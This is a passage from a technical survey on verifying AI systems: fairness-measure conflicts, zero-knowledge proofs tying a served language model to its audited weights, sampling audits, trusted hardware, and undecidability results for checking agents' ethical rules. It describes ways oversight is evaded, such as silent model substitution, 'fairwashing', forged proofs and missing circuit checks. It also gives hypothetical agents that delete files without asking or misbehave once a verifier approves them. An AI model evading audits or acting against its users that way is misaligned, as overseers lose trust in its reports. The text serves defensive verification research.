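Group measures also conflict with each other. Suppose a network flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. In group A, 50 per cent of applicants would default, and in group B, 20 per cent. The network has the same precision in both groups, with 80 per cent of the people it flags going on to default if given a loan. It also has the same miss rate, failing to flag 20 per cent of those who would default. The lender therefore refuses 20 per cent of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, but only 5 per cent of those in group B.

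| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group that would default, then

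false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and miss rate are equal across groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the network flags no one wrongly or misses everyone who would default. Reducing group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent would mean wrongly flagging only 25 people. If the miss rate stayed the same, precision in group A would rise to 94 per cent and no longer match group B's. If precision stayed the same, the network could flag only 100 of the 500 people who would default, a miss rate of 80 per cent.

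Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three fairness conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

A lender could therefore find a fairness measure that its network satisfies, give a valid zero-knowledge proof that it does, and not mention a large gap on another measure. The regulator has to choose the measure before the lender chooses what to prove. Some measures also need data that nobody has. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate its false-positive rate. A proof about that rate is no more reliable than the estimate.

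## Proving that the deployed language model is the one that was checked

A lender that has proved one network fair can still use another on its customers. FairProof prevents this by attaching a proof to every decision, but it handles networks of about 100 parameters, and a large language model has billions. A company that offers a language model over the internet can replace it without anyone outside noticing. It may do so to save money, since smaller language models cost less to run (Qu, Sun and colleagues, *zkGPT*). Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also describe "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased network and gives its users a biased one.

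Users can also get the wrong computation by accident, and an evaluation done before deployment is then a poor guide to the service they use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Kimi K2 language model, as served by some companies, was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference copy on a coarse measure of how it called tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it.

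### One commitment for the test and the service

The remedy is to tie the evaluation and the service to the same commitment:

1. After training, the company publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Every evaluation or proof made before deployment refers to that commitment, and the regulator approves the commitment instead of a product name.
3. For each answer, the company proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt.

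If the company serves other weights that give a different answer, it can't produce the third proof, because the commitment is binding.

Such a proof shows which computation ran, but not whether the answer was acceptable. If the committed language model explains how to poison someone, the proof is still valid. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that its protocol does not guarantee correct registration of the language model or the model's "semantic model quality".

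A proof can also cover only part of the model's computation. Liang, Li and colleagues split a language model into a large part made of additions and multiplications and a small part that supplies correction values, such as the factors that keep numbers in range. Their proof covers the large part and assumes the correction values are correct. False values could therefore produce a wrong answer with a valid proof, unless someone checks them separately.

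Another gap is that companies often place hidden instructions in the prompt before the user's text, and the same weights can behave very differently depending on them. If these instructions are secret, the company has to commit to them as well. The tools and approval steps around the language model still need a workflow check.

### Checking a matrix product at random points

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built *zkLLM*, which they describe as the first zero-knowledge proof system specialised for large language models. In their scenario, a law enforcement agency sends test prompts to a model whose architecture is public and whose weights are secret.

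Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. zkLLM checks the products with the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a long calculation with a few tests at random points. Suppose the company has committed to three matrices and claims that A times B equals C:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

1. The regulator picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3. The 2 is for mixing rows: multiply the second row by 2 and the first by 1 − 2, then add. This turns A into (5, 6). The 3 mixes columns in the same way and turns B into (8, 10). Applying both mixes to C gives the single number 100.
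2. If C is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must equal 100. To prove it, the company draws a straight line through each pair of values: 5 + t passes through 5 and 6, and 8 + 2t passes through 8 and 10. It sends the product of the lines, 40 + 18t + 2t².
3. The regulator checks that the values of this polynomial at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100.
4. The regulator picks another random number, t = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. The company proves from its commitments that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 there, and 9 × 16 is indeed 144.

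If the company had claimed 51 instead of 50 in C, the mix would have given 106, and the company would have needed a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to that. Such a polynomial agrees with the true one for at most two values of t, so in a real system a check at a random t will almost certainly detect it.

With 4,096 columns in A instead of two, the company and the regulator repeat steps 2 and 3 twelve times, and each round halves the length of the sum. Proving time grows with the number of entries in the matrices, whereas standard matrix multiplication takes time proportional to the product of their three dimensions. Proving that a large matrix product is correct can therefore take less time than computing it. The zero-knowledge version masks the polynomials, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

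### Functions that need a table

Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions that additions and multiplications cannot express exactly. zkLLM handles these with public tables of inputs and outputs, as PANDA does, and the company proves that each of its secret input-output pairs is in the table. Older methods processed the entries one at a time, but Sun and colleagues designed theirs so that a graphics processor can handle them in parallel.

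Single values are enough to show the method. Let the table contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the secret values be 1, 1 and 3. The company counts how often each table entry occurs among the secret values, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 1. Then, wherever the fractions are defined,

1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3) = 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3)

The left side has one fraction for each secret value, and the right side has one for each table entry that occurs, multiplied by its count. The regulator tests the equation at one random X. If the last secret value were 5, the left side would contain 1/(X + 5), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal for every X.

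As with the hidden test point in zero-knowledge model checking, the company has to commit to its counts before it learns X.

To check a function, the company multiplies each output by a random number from the regulator and adds the result to the corresponding input. One lookup then checks the input and output together.

The softmax function, which a language model's attention layers use to set how much each word influences the others, is harder. It turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by the total. Every weight depends on the whole row, so a table would need an entry for every possible row. zkLLM avoids the division by subtracting a number from all the scores, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. For two scores of 0, that number is about 0.693, and each exponential is then 0.5. The company proves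 that the results add up to 1 within a small tolerance, which rules out a number that is far off, but it does not prove how it calculated the number.

The exponentials still need a table, and a single one would be enormous. Splitting the exponent into digits solves this. For example,

e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07)

so three tables of ten entries can replace one of 1,000. zkLLM splits each exponent into five digits with 65,536 possible values each. A single table would need 2⁸⁰ entries. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that uses pieces of 5 to 12 bits and covers most of the common functions.

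The proof uses whole-number arithmetic, so it applies to a rounded version of the language model. On average, rounding makes little difference. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.036 to 7.049. But if two possible next words are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and that may change the rest of the answer. To avoid such mismatches, the company would have to evaluate and serve the rounded version.

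### Thirteen minutes for one pass

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on a single A100 graphics processor. Each proof covered one pass through the language model with an input of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights (once) | 531 s | 986 s |
| Prove one pass | 620 s | 803 s |
| Check the proof | 2.36 s | 3.95 s |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 188 kB |

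A language model makes a new pass for each token it writes. If every token had its own proof, at 803 seconds each, proving a 2,000-token answer from the larger language model would take about 18.6 days. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a similar estimate and add about 23 days for commitments. This is a mistake because the company commits to the weights only once, which takes about 16 minutes.

The company should not need a separate proof for each token either. Once the answer is finished, the company can feed the prompt and the answer into the language model together, and a single pass computes the scores for every position. One proof, taking about 13 minutes, could cover the whole text, up to 2,048 tokens.

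That proof would also have to cover the rule that picks each token from the scores. Otherwise the company could write any text itself and still truthfully prove which scores the language model gives that text. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to methods that record only a language model's internal values. If the rule involves chance, someone also has to fix the random numbers beforehand, or the company could generate answers until it got one it preferred.

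Newer systems have not clearly solved the speed problem. According to Karvonen and colleagues, *ZKTorch* (2025), which compiles many kinds of network into proofs, needs 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter language model and less than half a second to check the result. However, they timed the main operations separately instead of making a complete proof, and used an input of only 512 tokens.

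Generating a proof takes minutes per answer, which is too slow for a conversation, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers afterwards. Suppose the company secretly uses another language model for 1 per cent of its answers. If the regulator picks 300 answers at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one comes from the wrong model. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs take 2.8 days on one graphics processor. When the company gives its answers, it must not know which ones the regulator will pick. A sample of this size would probably miss a substitution that affects only one customer or one answer in a million.

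### Opening one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work by checking only a small part of each computation. The company first commits to the model's weights with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal one entry and prove that the entry belongs to the commitment. For each computation, it then records the value of every unit in the network and commits to that record in the same way.

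The regulator picks a random unit in the output layer. The company reveals that unit's value, the values of all the units that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, so the regulator can recompute the value. The regulator then picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check until the path reaches the input. Checking a single unit would be less effective, because in the experiments a substituted network usually differed from the approved one only in the later layers. A complete path also ties the output to the actual input.

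The company's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, no network with very different behaviour passed the check as the committed one. Three ways of forging the record also failed on every path examined, including one that started from the correct output and swapped the most and least likely tokens.

The formal guarantee from Anchuri and colleagues covers only a company that runs a substantially different network and records its values honestly. One path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a company that alters a single unit in a layer of 4,096, so the regulator would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. The method is also not zero-knowledge, since the regulator sees every weight the company opens.

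An alternative is to have two competing companies run the same language model, which works if at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the companies compare their records of the computation at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where the records first diverge, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, finding the first step on which they disagree takes about 30 comparisons. The client then recomputes only that step to see which company is wrong.

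*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer of the model its own zero-knowledge proof and uses a chain of hashes to force the output of one layer to be the input of the next. Without the chain, a company could prove one layer for one text and the next layer for another. Together, the layer proofs are as strong as a single large proof if the auditor checks every layer. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

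An auditor with little time can check just the layers that affect the output most. On GPT-2, an early language model, the best half of the layers accounts for 65 per cent of the total sensitivity, compared with 54 per cent for a random half. However, a company that knows which layers the auditor will skip can cheat in those. The largest complete layer in Wang's proof tests had a width of 128, compared with 768 for GPT-2. The figure of about 14 minutes for proofs of all twelve GPT-2 layers is a projection.

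### Running the language model again

A regulator who has a copy of the weights can run the language model again, without a zero-knowledge proof. But the rerun often gives a different answer even when the model is the same. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

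The Token-DiFR method separates harmless differences, such as those caused by rounding, from real ones. Many systems choose the next token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The company and the regulator agree on a seed, the number used to generate the noise, so that both add the same noise. The regulator then feeds the prompt and the company's answer into a trusted copy of the model to find which token the copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98 per cent of the tokens match. Where they differ, the regulator measures how far the total for the company's token falls below the highest total. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that the company ran something else.

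One token is weak evidence, so the regulator averages the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished almost perfectly between a language model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. A variant called Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens, but it requires the company to send a compressed record of the language model's internal values with each answer.

Token-DiFR costs the company nothing extra, and anyone can use it on language models with public weights. If the weights are secret, the company would have to give a copy of them to the regulator or to a third party both trust. The method is best at detecting persistent differences. If a company changed a few important words in one answer, the change might fall within normal variation and go undetected.

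### Trusted hardware

A company can also run the language model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program loaded into it and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program checks the hash of the weights, a regulator can use the signature to confirm that the approved language model is running. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and Wang suggests such hardware for live conversations because his own proofs are too slow for them.

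*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, applies the idea to evaluations. The company loads its weights and the auditor loads confidential test questions into the same protected environment. Neither can see what the other loaded, and both receive a signed result.

The regulator has to trust the processor and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, sometimes by measuring timing or connecting equipment to the memory. The company is well placed to try this because the machine is usually in its own building. An attacker who steals a signing key can sign false results, whereas access to the company's machines does not help anyone forge a zero-knowledge proof.

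### What an auditor receives

The same proofs can certify a test score. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Kang et al., 2024), a company commits to its training data and weights, then answers an auditor's questions about them with zero-knowledge proofs. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) combines proofs of individual outputs into a certificate that a secret network reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on a public dataset. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) presents ZKMLOps, which builds such proofs into the routine development and release of a network, and tests it on an audit of financial risk.

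zkLLMPoT applies the idea to language models and fixes the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses how to calculate the score and which values are acceptable.
2. The company commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts.
4. The company calculates the score and sends it with a proof.

The auditor gets a commitment, a number and a proof, and sees neither the weights nor the training data. Because the company commits before it sees the texts, it can't train the language model to do well on them. But it can train the next version on them, so the auditor needs new texts each time.

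Liang, Guo and colleagues suggest several scores, including the difference in the language model's performance between two groups of people and how readily the model refuses harmful requests. The refusal score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a refusal the auditor has written, so a lower score is better.

An average score can hide the worst case. Suppose one language model refuses each of 100 harmful requests with probability 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.105. Another refuses 99 of them with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.001. Its score of 0.079 is better, although it almost never refuses the last request. An auditor who cares about the worst case has to ask for the worst value in step 1, because the proof will not reveal the individual results.

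The proving time is easier to justify for an audit than for a service, because the company runs the audit only once for each version. At zkLLM's speed, proofs for 3,000 test prompts on the larger language model would take about 28 days on one graphics processor, or less than 7 hours on 100. The result still has the limits of any test on a sample, and it applies to the service only if later proofs use the same commitment.

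### Missing checks in the circuit

Before anyone can prove that a network produced an answer, software has to translate the network into a circuit, which is a list of equations. If an equation is missing, the company can satisfy the rest with numbers that the network never computed.

Division shows how this can happen. After a multiplication, the numbers have to be scaled down again, so the circuit divides by a fixed number and drops the remainder. To divide 17 by 5, the company supplies a quotient q and a remainder r that satisfy

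17 = 5q + r

The right answer is q = 3 and r = 2. But q = 0 and r = 17 also satisfy the equation, as do infinitely many other pairs of whole numbers. The circuit therefore needs to check that r lies between 0 and 4. Without this check, the company could choose q freely and manipulate the rest of the computation. The regulator would not notice, because the proof would be valid for the faulty circuit.

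Such checks slow down the proof, so developers have an incentive to remove them. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 48.7 per cent of the equations and checks in its test circuits were unnecessary because others already implied them. Removing these cut proving time by a third on average.

Removing one redundant check from a circuit can make another check necessary. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Removing either range check is safe, because the sum and the other check imply it. Removing both would let x = 50 and y = −40 pass. Xue and colleagues' tool records which remaining equations justify each removal, so that two checks can't be used to justify removing each other.

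### When the attacker can predict the challenge

A proof system can fail even when its circuit is complete. Many systems use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which calculates the regulator's random challenges with a hash function, as in the version of Schnorr's protocol that needs no live exchange. The usual security argument assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, but a real hash function is a short program that other programs can run.

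Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack a widely studied proof system based on GKR, a protocol built from sumchecks. Roughly, they designed a computation that runs the hash function itself, computes the challenge in advance and sets its values so that a false result passes. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on proof systems that researchers had designed to fail.

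The attacker has to choose the computation, so a regulator can reduce the risk by specifying the circuit instead of accepting one from the company. Agreeing on a circuit is harder when the architecture is secret too. The regulator can also send truly random challenges in a live exchange, as in zkLLM's protocol, but this leaves no proof file that would convince others.

### Who checks the checker

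The software that accepts or rejects a proof can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) examines this problem for the solvers that much of formal verification relies on. If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them, but if it reports that none exist, there is nothing to check unless it also produces a certificate.

Philipp found defects in three certificate checkers and five solvers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input. Another, Z3, sometimes reported that a formula had no solution when it had one. Adedeji and colleagues relied on "no solution" answers from Z3 when they tested whether their mental health rules excluded each violation. Their results may still be correct, but the defect is a reason to ask for certificates.

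Philipp's remedy is to accept a solver's answer only if a checker with its own machine-checked proof of correctness accepts the certificate. AI agents wrote the checkers and their proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. In one test, Philipp swapped two exit commands in a checker, and the altered program still passed verification even though it now printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. He extended the specification to cover that step, but users still have to trust the code that prints the message, the programs that read the input files, and the human reviewer.

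These checkers handle ordinary solver certificates, not zero-knowledge proofs. The code that verifies a zkLLM proof would need similar treatment before a regulator could rely on it without trusting its programmers.

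## Whether one checker could judge every agent

The checks described so far each suit one kind of agent. AJPF runs programs written in certain agent languages, Agentproof reads workflows from four frameworks, and PANDA needs a neural network. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate, shows that nobody can build the single checker a regulator might prefer, which would take any agent's code and a rule and always decide correctly whether the agent follows the rule.

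The argument has three premises:

1. An agent can be any program.
2. Obeying an ethical rule is a non-trivial property of behaviour. "Of behaviour" means that two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs get the same verdict. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it.
3. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program. This is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

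Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, supports the first premise with physics. An intelligent machine is a physical device, and as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can compute anything a physical device can. This shows that every agent is a program. But the conclusion needs something closer to the converse, that agents are varied enough to contain any program as a part. Ignoring memory limits, an agent that can write and run its own code meets this condition, but an eight-node Agentproof workflow treated as a bare graph does not.

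### An agent with a program in the background

The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, stops if H predicts that D runs for ever, and runs for ever if H predicts that D stops. H would be wrong about D either way.

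For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and, if P stops, deletes the user's files without asking. This agent breaks the asking rule if P stops, and obeys it if P runs forever, because then it never deletes anything. A checker that could judge every such agent would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

Rice's theorem follows in the same way. An agent that never does anything either has the property or lacks it. If the opposite is true of an agent Q, we can build a third agent that runs P and then behaves like Q. This third agent behaves like Q if P stops and like the inactive agent if P doesn't, so deciding whether it has the property would also decide whether P stops.

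Even a short program P can make the agent hard to judge. For example, P might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To judge the resulting agent, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, point out that Rice's theorem does not carry over directly to robots, because a robot keeps receiving input and always responds in finite time. The construction still works with a small change. The agent does useful work, asks before every deletion, and runs one more step of P after each request. It deletes files without asking only if P stops. The agent answers every request promptly, but whether it always obeys the rule still depends on whether P stops. It needs unbounded memory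 because P may need it.

A checker that tries every input for longer and longer times will eventually catch every agent that breaks the asking rule, because any violation appears in a finite run. But no checker can also confirm every agent that obeys the rule.

### The published results and their assumptions

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make the robot itself the checker in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They refine the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. Their robot has two options, one of them clearly better, and chance plays no part in the outcome. Yet the robot cannot compute which option is better, because that depends on whether another agent's program halts. A robot might, for example, have to decide whether to release a machine whose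 unfamiliar software may end in an attack.

Englert and colleagues admit that the situation is artificial. The argument also needs a whole family of unknown programs, because for any single program one of the two options is right, and a robot could have that choice built in. The thought experiment does show that some specifications are impossible to meet. If "always choose the better option" requires solving the halting problem, no robot satisfies it, so no verifier could confirm that one does.

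Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program would harm humans. As Fox explains, they assumed a precise definition of harm and a machine that acts only through its program's output. They called a machine contained if it never produces a harmful output. Under those assumptions, containment is a property of the program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

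Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann consider an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it interact with other robots. They conclude that no deterministic procedure lets the observer tell, for all robots and within feasible limits, whether a robot will always obey a given non-trivial rule. Their first result rules out any algorithm if robots have unlimited memory. The second covers robots with limited memory and holds even if the observer's procedure is not an algorithm, but it needs more detailed assumptions. For instance, a robot must know the program and internal state of any robot it tries to disrupt, and in certain exceptional situations its message must depend only on the other robot's program, state and surroundings. The second result therefore doesn't cover agents that cannot read each other's programs.

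In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has already written a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They ask whether a verifier could determine that a system's outputs will always pass the judge. Their informal proof resembles Turing's. A system that contains a copy of the verifier can run it on its own code, then misbehave if the verdict is favourable and behave well if it is not.

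In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the impossibility of containment and of verifying robot ethics among the proven theorems. They also warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

### Judging how a program computes

Fox rejects the second premise. He argues that whether a machine is moral may depend on how it computes as well as what it outputs. In his example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that finds the best answer too late has not behaved morally, even if a faster program with the same output would have. He makes a similar point about containment. A machine that writes a secret into its working memory and then erases it may leak the secret to anyone watching the memory,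 even though it never outputs the secret.

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on a program's input and output, so it does not apply if morality includes a time limit. Fox offers the time limit as a conjecture, and he proves that a property outside the theorem's scope can still be undecidable.

The background agent shows that a time limit does not help much. Running one extra step of P takes almost no time, so the agent can meet any deadline that leaves a little slack. A checker for the rule "answer within a second and never delete without asking" would still have to find out whether P stops. For rules of this kind, the halting reduction rules out a checker that could judge every agent, though Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone does not.

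### One agent at a time

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that could check every program, but, as Fox emphasises, it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program obeys a rule. The search through five pairs, for example, proved that the consent agent obeys the asking rule. However, each new kind of agent may need a new model, invariant or idea, and the Goldbach example shows that even a few lines of code can require an idea that is very hard to find.

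If an agent rewrites its own code, the program that passed the check may not be the one that later runs. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents each rewrite as a computable function that turns one program into the next. He proves that if the function makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite preserves its safety status. One condition is that a permanently inactive program counts as unsafe, so the proof does not cover a pure prohibition such as the asking rule, although a slightly different condition would cover it.

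Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That conclusion is stronger than his theorem supports. Suppose an agent rewrites the wording of its questions every week but cannot change the code that makes it ask before deleting anything. Its behaviour never stops changing, but one proof that it asks before deleting covers every future version. Restricting the permitted changes in this way takes away some of the agent's freedom to improve itself, and he lists such a restriction among the practical options.

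### A checker that may refuse

A checker can also approve only the agents for which it finds a proof. It then never approves a bad agent, but it rejects some good ones. For example, Agentproof would reject the background agent if its graph contained a route to the deletion tool that bypassed the human step, whether or not P ever stops. Few regulators would object to that rejection. CROWN's rejections are a bigger problem, because many of the properties it fails to certify may hold.

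A better method of proof can reduce wrongful rejections but never eliminate them for arbitrary programs. Suppose every agent that obeys the asking rule had a certificate, and a program could check certificates. A regulator could then run two searches side by side, one through all finite runs for a violation and the other through all possible certificates for a valid one. One search would always succeed, so the regulator could decide every case. Since that is impossible, some obedient agents have no certificate, whatever form of certificate the regulator accepts.

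Gumbau Mezquita describes the same drawback for an agent that must prove each action safe before taking it. The checker can stay small and fast, but the agent cannot perform safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The developer has the difficult task of finding the proof, just as a company using zero-knowledge model checking has to find its own ranking function.

He also argues that checkers of this kind are easy to evade. For any checker that examines finitely many inputs and outputs at each stage, he constructs an evolving system that behaves correctly on those inputs and violates the rule on others. This is a sound argument against relying on tests. He extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that nobody can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a checker that reads the code does not need to inspect them one by one. For the secret timer that falls by 3 at each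 step, adding two inequalities covered every possible value.

### Building agents that can be checked

Melo and colleagues conclude from their proof that, since nobody can verify an arbitrary system after it is built, developers should build systems from parts with proven properties. The developer starts with a finite set of components and operations, proves that the components have the desired property and that the operations preserve it, and can then combine them in unlimited ways.

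This works well for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. Ethical properties are often harder to combine. A component that reads medical records and one that sends emails may each be harmless, but an agent containing both can leak the records. The developer therefore has to prove something about each way of connecting the parts.

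Loops are the main reason an agent might never halt. A language model always finishes calculating the next token, but it may never produce the token that ends its answer, so existing systems cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the language model repeatedly adds a second loop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole run, or a final state that the agent is certain to reach and can never leave.

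They say that guaranteed halting makes the agent's other properties decidable, but this holds only if the length of the run and the size of the inputs are also limited in advance. For example, a version of the background agent could let its user choose any number of days of service, run one step of P each day, and then shut down. Every run would end, but a checker would still have to determine whether P stops to tell whether any run breaks the rule. With a limit of 365 days, the checker could tell by running 365 steps of P. However, the limit would also make the agent stop on schedule even if it were halfway through a task, which may be acceptable for an email assistant but not for an aircraft in flight.

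Melo and colleagues also propose a filter, in which the judge checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with a prepared output that it accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, the filtered system always satisfies the judge, even when the model is malicious. They acknowledge that the filter adds running time and may reduce accuracy. They also assume that every situation has an acceptable output. The smart home's prepared output was to do nothing, which left people in the house during a fire at night. A filter that checks outputs one at a time can also miss a cumulative violation. Unless the judge sees the payment history, it might pass a hundred €10 payments when the user allowed only €500 in total.

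### Decidable but out of reach

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is in principle solvable for real machines. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If a program without outside input has not stopped after 2^M steps, the computer has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The checker needs only enough extra memory to count the steps.

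Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a check covers only one fixed system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita infers that safety across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable. However, a regulator licensing one agent on known hardware does not need a guarantee for every configuration. The time a check takes is a more serious obstacle. The table assumes a checker examines a million states per second.

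| Yes-or-no variables | States | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 1 second |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |

Some checkers are far slower. On the robot governor, AJPF got through only six or seven states per second.

Melo and colleagues recognise that a network with L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs, so testing them all is decidable but intractable. They suggest limiting systems to about 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a megabit of memory. By the table's measure, even 2⁸⁰ is far too many to check one at a time.

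Checking remains hard in the worst case, even with better algorithms. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard if the specification language is expressive enough. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Refuting even the linear properties of ReLU networks that PANDA deals with is NP-complete.

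### What symbolic search and abstraction recover

The worst case is not the usual one, and a checker rarely has to visit states individually. A symbolic model checker handles whole sets of states as formulas. Suppose an agent has 100 yes-or-no variables. One of them, "asked", becomes true when the agent asks the user and then stays true. Another, "act", can become true only if "asked" is already true. The formula

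act is false, or asked is true

describes three quarters of all the combinations, about 9.5 × 10²⁹ states, and mentions only two variables. As with the consent agent's certificate, the checker only has to confirm that the starting state is in this set and that no transition leads out of it. The agent then never acts before asking, whatever the other 98 variables do.

Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues used this symbolic approach in 1990 to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. They stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that merge identical branches. nuXmv, the model checker in CaMeLoT, also works symbolically. The diagrams stay small only if the system has a regular structure. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a decision diagram for multiplication grows exponentially with the number of binary digits, whatever order it tests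 them in. An agent whose permissions depend on multiplying two large numbers could therefore need a diagram too large for the method to handle, even with far fewer than 100 variables.

Abstraction simplifies the model before the search begins. The checker might keep only the variables "asked" and "act", which leaves four states. It then ignores any condition on a discarded variable, as CaMeLoT ignores the conditions of loops and branches. This means it misses no violation but can raise false alarms.

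For example, the agent might have an emergency route to deletion that opens only when the disk is both full and empty. The simplified model omits the disk variables, so the route appears to be open. The checker can test this counterexample against the full model, find that it is impossible, restore the disk variables and search again. Clarke and colleagues automated this cycle in 2000 and called it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The cycle always ends on a finite model, at worst after restoring every variable, but it may run forever on the background agent, because each round might establish only that P has not stopped within some number of steps.

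## Guaranteed safe AI and the need for a model of the world

A model checker explores only the behaviour included in its model. Some of that behaviour belongs to the agent and some to its environment, such as whether a message arrives or where a pedestrian walks. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) separates the two by requiring a system M, running in an environment E, to satisfy a property P. This makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between the environment model and the real world the reality gap, and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

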